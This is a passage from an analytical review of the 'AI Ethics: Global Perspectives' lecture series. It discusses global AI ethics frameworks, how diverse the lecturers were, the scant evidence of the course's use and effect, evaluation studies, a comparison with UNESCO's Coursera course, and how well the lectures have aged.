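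Bottino's concern about technology also applies to the Act, which covers companies anywhere in the world that put AI systems on the EU market, according to the law firm Cooley in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. A Brazilian company that sells to European hospitals must follow rules that Brazilians had no vote on. The company may still prefer one demanding law to 27 national ones.

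### Ten lessons and the problem of a global framework

In 2022, Sampriti Saxena and Verhulst drew ten lessons from the modules and from conversations with the lecturers. Three are about who takes part. They call for broadening the conversation, treating the public as a stakeholder, and putting diversity and inclusion at the centre of ethics. Six others call for effective accountability, trust, asking the right questions, independent research, keeping humans at the centre, and shared responsibility. The tenth is titled "The Challenge and Potential for a Global Framework".

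Several of the lessons match remarks from the panels. Danya Glabau had spoken about asking the right questions, and Shannon Vallor about trust. Benjamins and Serge Abiteboul had both called for ethics research independent of commercial interests, even though Benjamins worked for a large telecoms company. The first nine lessons are hard to disagree with, partly because they are so general. For example, a company and its critics could both support "Humans at the Center" and still disagree about every system the company sells.

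The tenth is more difficult because it conflicts with how Saxena and Verhulst introduce the list. They say people should not assume one approach will satisfy different cultural and societal expectations. If that is right, it isn't obvious what a global framework would contain.

In *Three challenges for a global AI ethics* (2025), Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher at the University of Vienna, starts with the usual answer to this problem, that human rights can be the foundation of a global AI ethics because they belong to everyone. UNESCO's recommendation on AI takes this approach. Coeckelbergh agrees with the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong that this approach does not deal adequately with culture. Western countries have often shaped the human rights agenda, people interpret the same rights differently, and some cultures give more weight to the community than to individual rights such as privacy.

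A smaller foundation might be easier to accept. The theologian Hans Küng proposed a minimal global ethics based on human dignity, human rights, solidarity and peace. But people can agree on a word and still disagree about what to do. Coeckelbergh mentions that people have used dignity to argue both for and against care robots for the elderly, so a framework requiring respect for dignity would not settle the question Vallor discussed in her lecture.

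Coeckelbergh is more sympathetic to ethical pluralism, which the information ethicists Charles Ess and Rafael Capurro defended. On this view, people look for common ground through respectful, continuing dialogue and do not need to fix it in advance. The common ground may include human rights alongside other values, and different cultures can apply a shared value in different ways. Coeckelbergh also draws on the philosopher John Dewey's idea of ethics as experiment to argue that, since nobody has much experience with AI, people from different cultures may think of better solutions together than any of them would alone.

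This avoids imposing one culture's values at the start, but it still requires a moral commitment. Participants must already accept that they should listen to one another and that no culture has the whole truth. Someone who believes that their religion or nation has it would reject the procedure before the dialogue began. This pluralist foundation is less demanding than a list of rights, and more people may be able to accept it.

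Coeckelbergh worries more about politics. Nationalism and the rivalry between the United States and China make open dialogue unlikely, so he considers a second route based on self-interest. Governments might accept a few rules because unrestrained competition would leave them all worse off, much as Thomas Hobbes thought people would accept a government to escape a war of all against all. They would not need to share any values. But the most powerful countries could write most of such a contract, which would leave Bottino's complaint unanswered. Coeckelbergh thinks combining this route with the moral one may be realistic, though he expects little success without political change.

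He also thinks a global ethics should extend beyond humans, and cites the Māori view that rivers, mountains and forests are connected with all other life. This directly challenges the lesson about keeping humans at the centre. Saxena and Verhulst presumably meant that people should matter more than technology, but a framework with that title could still exclude a river that New Zealand law treats as a person.

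### How global was the course?

The organisers' figure of 25 countries by the end of 2022 gives little indication of how evenly the lecturers were spread. The workplaces of 23 lecturers are reasonably clear from the launch announcement, the panel summaries and notices of later modules. Nine of them worked outside Europe and North America when they contributed: two each in Australia and Brazil, one each in New Zealand, Japan, Singapore and Ghana, and one at an African research centre.

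Only four of the nine, Jerry John Kponyo, Maha Jouini, Steibel and Bottino, represented institutions in the Global South. Spain alone also had four. None of the 23 worked in India or China. The sample covers only part of the teaching staff, which had reached 40 by mid-2022, so a full list could change the proportions. Still, the course was more representative than the guidelines that Jobin and colleagues surveyed, in which no African or South American country was represented independently.

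Some modules also dealt directly with the Global South. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform lists one on AI and inequality in the Middle East and North Africa, and another on "ethics dumping", which means moving ethically doubtful work to countries with weaker protections.

Teaching only in English let lecturers from many countries reach one audience but excluded many of the people they discussed. It may also have narrowed the discussion. An older catalogue entry from the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform lists a module called "Ethics Applied to AI: A matter of cultures and words". If words such as "fairness" mean different things in different places, lecturers who all use the English word may seem to agree more than they do.

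At the end of the first panel, Kponyo said that diversity opens a decision to different perspectives. Glabau agreed that it helps, but said that it does not always mean a focus on justice, because a "diverse individual" could still care more about making money than about a community's well-being, according to The GovLab. By the same reasoning, drawing lecturers evenly from many countries would not guarantee that focus. For example, an executive from Lagos might argue for fewer rules on facial recognition, while a researcher in Brooklyn might argue for giving the people it affects a veto.

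## Who has used the course, and is there evidence that it works?

Nobody seems to have published a count of the people who have taken AI Ethics: Global Perspectives, or a study of what they learned. The public evidence of use consists of a few catalogues that recommend the course, two websites that have reused single lectures, and one viewing figure of doubtful value.

### Listings and reused lectures

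The European Union's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform recommends the course to students and graduates from bachelor's to doctoral level, with anywhere from no work experience to more than ten years. It lists the duration as six months of light part-time study.

Malta's digital skills site has the same description as the older EU entry, but its other details seem to belong to a different course. It lists a fee and classroom assessment, although the course is free and online, and gives a length of up to a week and a target group of people who need retraining for work. In Canada, We Count, a project on AI and inclusion at the Inclusive Design Research Centre, lists the course under data science education and rates it as intermediate. The EU, Maltese and We Count entries all give the old figure of 19 modules.

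A listing shows that somebody recommended the course, not that anyone took it. An editor can copy a description without watching any lectures, and the Maltese entry suggests that this happens.

Reuse of a single lecture is slightly better evidence, because somebody had to choose it. CIDOB, the Barcelona research centre, put Stefaan Verhulst's module on AI localism on its website about AI in cities. But CIDOB was connected to the course, since its own Marta Galceran also lectured for it. Foresight for Development, a website with many African themes and no obvious connection to the organisers, put a lecture on the African philosophy of Ubuntu at the top of a list of 25 videos about the future of AI ethics. The lecturer starts from Ubuntu's central idea, "I am because we are", compares it with the principles behind UNESCO's 2021 recommendation, and argues for a more inclusive AI ethics.

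The graduate school at TUM, one of the founding partners, advertised the course. No university syllabus, library guide or training programme is known to assign the lectures. Some teachers may assign them without any public record, since many universities keep their reading lists behind a login.

### How many people watched?

The only viewing figure comes from a third-party site that mirrors videos. In November 2024, about two years after publication, its copy of *The Role of Culture in AI Ethics*, a lecture from an Eastern perspective, showed 398 plays, or about four a week. It isn't clear whether the site copied the number from YouTube or counted its own visitors, and the figure for one lecture can't represent a course of more than sixty.

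The page gives the lengths of four lectures, which run from 32 to 45 minutes. It also shows that the live panels continued after the spring and summer of 2021, with the ninth in June 2022 and the twelfth on 17 February 2023.

The organisers' own figures cover what they produced, not how many people used it. The GovLab's *2021 Year in Review* mentions the 20 experts, and the 2022 review counts modules, new lectures and instructors' countries. Yet the 2022 review also reports that 21 people from 14 countries attended that year's Data Stewards Academy, an eight-week training programme. Participants are easier to count when a programme admits a fixed group than when anyone can watch a free lecture. Still, the organisers could have published how many people signed up for monthly updates or how often their own videos were played.

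The ten lessons that Saxena and Verhulst drew in 2022 are evidence of what the teachers thought, not of what anyone learned.

The GovLab has since taken an interest in stronger evidence about other training. In autumn 2026, it described the first report from an observatory run by InnovateUS, which trains public servants. The results on confidence after training were encouraging, but the observatory had not yet found out whether the training changed people's everyday work or improved services for residents.

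### What would an evaluation measure?

A study of a much shorter course shows how a course like this might be evaluated and how easily the results can mislead. *The AI Policy Module* (Weichert, Dunlap and colleagues, 2025) describes three 75-minute lectures added to a graduate course on computing ethics. The lectures covered the politics of technology, algorithmic bias, and AI policy in governments and companies. In a small-group assignment, students also explored an AI model's safeguards and proposed a policy to prevent harm.

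Forty-four students filled in a survey beforehand and 30 afterwards. They rated their agreement with 14 statements, and the average rating changed by a statistically significant amount for six of them. Students worried more about the ethical impact of current AI (3.66 before, 4.10 after, with higher numbers meaning more agreement) and felt better able to discuss regulation (3.50 to 3.80). They agreed more strongly that governments and companies should do more to protect users (3.82 to 4.23) and society (3.95 to 4.33), but also agreed slightly more that the government already regulates AI adequately (2.41 to 2.67).

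The largest rise, from 3.11 to 3.67, was for following news about the regulation of technology. The share of students who planned to follow it rose from 45% to 53%, although the number fell from about 20 to about 16. If the less interested students were more likely to skip the second survey, the share could have risen without anyone changing their mind. The statement appears in the results as "I tend to follow/will follow news", so the wording may also have changed, and students may have reported a habit in the first survey and an intention in the second.

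Weichert and colleagues could have reduced the first problem by matching each student's two sets of answers, but they compared the later answers with the earlier average. With 14 statements and a 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about one significant result, so the six they found probably aren't all due to chance. They could still reflect which students stayed to answer the later survey. The study also had no comparison group, and the survey asked about opinions and confidence, so it can't show whether students got better at recognising a harmful system. Weichert and colleagues concluded that small amounts of teaching do not easily change students' fundamental attitudes, and a single 40-minute recorded lecture would presumably change them even less.

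Weak assessment is common in this field. Wiese, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *AI ethics education*, searched 2,668 records and found 25 studies of actual teaching published between 2018 and January 2023. A fifth reported no assessment. Exams were rare, teachers seldom stated what students should learn, and much of the assessment seemed to serve the researchers' publications more than the students. Few students appear to have had feedback they could use while still learning.

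Wiese and colleagues were also unimpressed by some of the positive results. In one study, students scored higher on a measure of AI literacy after spending three months learning about AI and writing stories about it. The reviewers thought some improvement was to be expected over such a long time, whatever the method.

None of the 25 studies dealt with teaching aimed at policymakers, business leaders or AI experts. Policymakers and business leaders are two of the main groups the partners wanted to reach, so the organisers could not have cited research on similar courses for these groups.

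A more convincing test would give people a task. For example, researchers could ask city officials to review a proposal for scoring tenants, then show a randomly chosen half the lectures by Jeannie Paterson and Julia Stoyanovich. Everyone would then review a second proposal. If the officials who had watched the lectures found more of its problems than the others, the lectures probably helped. NYU Tandon's launch announcement gave a more ambitious aim, to help institutions use AI more responsibly. To test that, the researchers would have to check months later whether the officials had changed a contract or rejected a system.

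### How does it compare with UNESCO's course?

In 2026 UNESCO, whose Information Ethics Working Group is a partner in the lecture series, launched a more conventional course on the teaching platform Coursera. It built the course with LG AI Research, the AI laboratory of the Korean company LG. The details below come from Coursera's launch announcement and the course page, *Global MOOC on the Ethics of AI* (a MOOC is a massive open online course).

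| | AI Ethics: Global Perspectives | UNESCO's course |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | More than 60 separate lectures with further material | 10 modules in sequence, with 38 videos and 20 readings |
| Length | Nearly 40 hours of lectures, if the four known lengths are typical | 9 or 10 hours |
| Assessment | None announced | Two assignments, with some grading by AI |
| Language | English | 11 languages according to Coursera, English according to the course page |
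| Certificate | None announced | Yes, and learners can share it online |
| Enrolment | No figure found | 7,999 in a copy of the page from August 2026 or later |

Enrolment grew quickly, from eight learners on an earlier copy of UNESCO's page to 7,999. That figure counts sign-ups, and UNESCO doesn't say how many people finished. Only 26 had left a review, or about one in 300. Most of them gave five stars, which suggests that they liked the course but is little evidence of what they learned. UNESCO therefore has much better evidence of demand than the organisers of the lecture series, but no better evidence that its course works.

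The price is also a little unclear, since Coursera calls the course free but the course page describes it as included in Coursera's paid subscription. The course may be free to watch, with a charge only for the certificate.

The lecture series covers a wider range of subjects than UNESCO's ten modules, which deal with broad topics such as fairness, privacy, sustainability and work. The series has lectures on narrower subjects that the modules have little room for, such as dentistry and hate speech in the Middle East. Separate lectures are also easy to reuse. A dentistry teacher can assign only the lecture on dentistry, much as CIDOB used only the module it needed.

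This freedom leaves learners without guidance. UNESCO's course starts with the foundations of ethics, moves through design and testing to particular problems, and ends with governance across countries, whereas viewers of the lecture series choose their own order. Someone who watched only Ken Ito's lecture might conclude that bias is a data problem and never hear Stoyanovich's reasons to doubt it.

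The course's other weakness is that it offers little practice. In Stoyanovich's own university course on responsible data science, which Wiese and colleagues describe, students work in pairs to audit an automated decision system of their choice. Someone who watches her recorded lecture has no such project and nobody to check their work. While the live panels lasted, viewers could put questions to the lecturers. UNESCO's two assignments are a modest improvement. Coursera also mentions hands-on projects but doesn't say whether these are the same two assignments.

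### How well have the lectures aged?

The GovLab counted 50 modules less than three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, so the lecturers must have recorded nearly all of them before general-purpose chatbots were widely used. None of the lecture titles in the catalogues and notices mentions chatbots or agents (AI systems that carry out tasks for a user). Some of the modules added later may cover these topics.

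The panellists' discussion of the EU's 2021 proposal for the AI Act is the most obviously dated material, and learners would do better to study the Act as it now stands. Mark Findlay's lecture on pandemic data and Nuria Oliver's on the Valencian response to COVID-19 are now historical, but they are still good case studies for anyone planning for the next emergency.

Ito's remedy, an independent examiner who measures every statistic in a data set, has held up less well. The examiner might manage this with a bank's loan records but would struggle with the vast amount of text used to train a chatbot. The examiner would also miss what the company did to the model afterwards. Weichert and colleagues' third lecture covered some of these later steps, such as training a model to follow instructions and restricting what it may produce.

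Danya Glabau's question in "AI for whom?" does not depend on the technology. Whether a chatbot that answers a clinic's phones helps patients or mainly saves money is still worth asking. Her idea of having review boards question algorithms early needs more adjustment, because a clinic buys access to a general-purpose model long after the research is over. Its board could only decide whether and how to use the product.

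Idoia Salazar's lecture "Alexa vs Alice" has a similar problem. Her advice to identify a system's cultural setting is reasonable for a system with one purpose in one country. The advice is much harder to follow for a chatbot that people in most of the world use for purposes its developers never chose, although the risk she described is, if anything, greater for such a chatbot.

Paterson's and Maui Hudson's arguments about consent have probably become stronger. Suppose a woman lets an agent read her email to arrange her appointments. She may not understand what the company can infer from years of messages, which was Paterson's complaint. Her friends and relatives wrote many of those messages, and nobody asked for their consent. It isn't obvious which community would hold Hudson's collective right over an inbox, but individual consent leaves the same gap.

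Ellen Broad's lecture on cybernetics may suit today's AI systems better than it suited many of those in use when she recorded it. An AI agent is itself a feedback loop because it acts, observes the result and acts again. Designers who follow her approach would want to know which people around the agent can stop it.

A learner in late 2026 would also need material on problems that the course does not seem to cover, judging by the known titles, such as chatbots that invent facts, or who is responsible when an AI agent makes a bad purchase. Wiese and colleagues found that teachers coped with how fast AI changes by using current examples and discussion. A teacher could do this with the older lectures, for instance by showing Shannon Vallor's "Do carebots care?" and asking students whether her view of trust applies to a chatbot that people confide in. Someone watching alone would have to think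 of the new example themselves.
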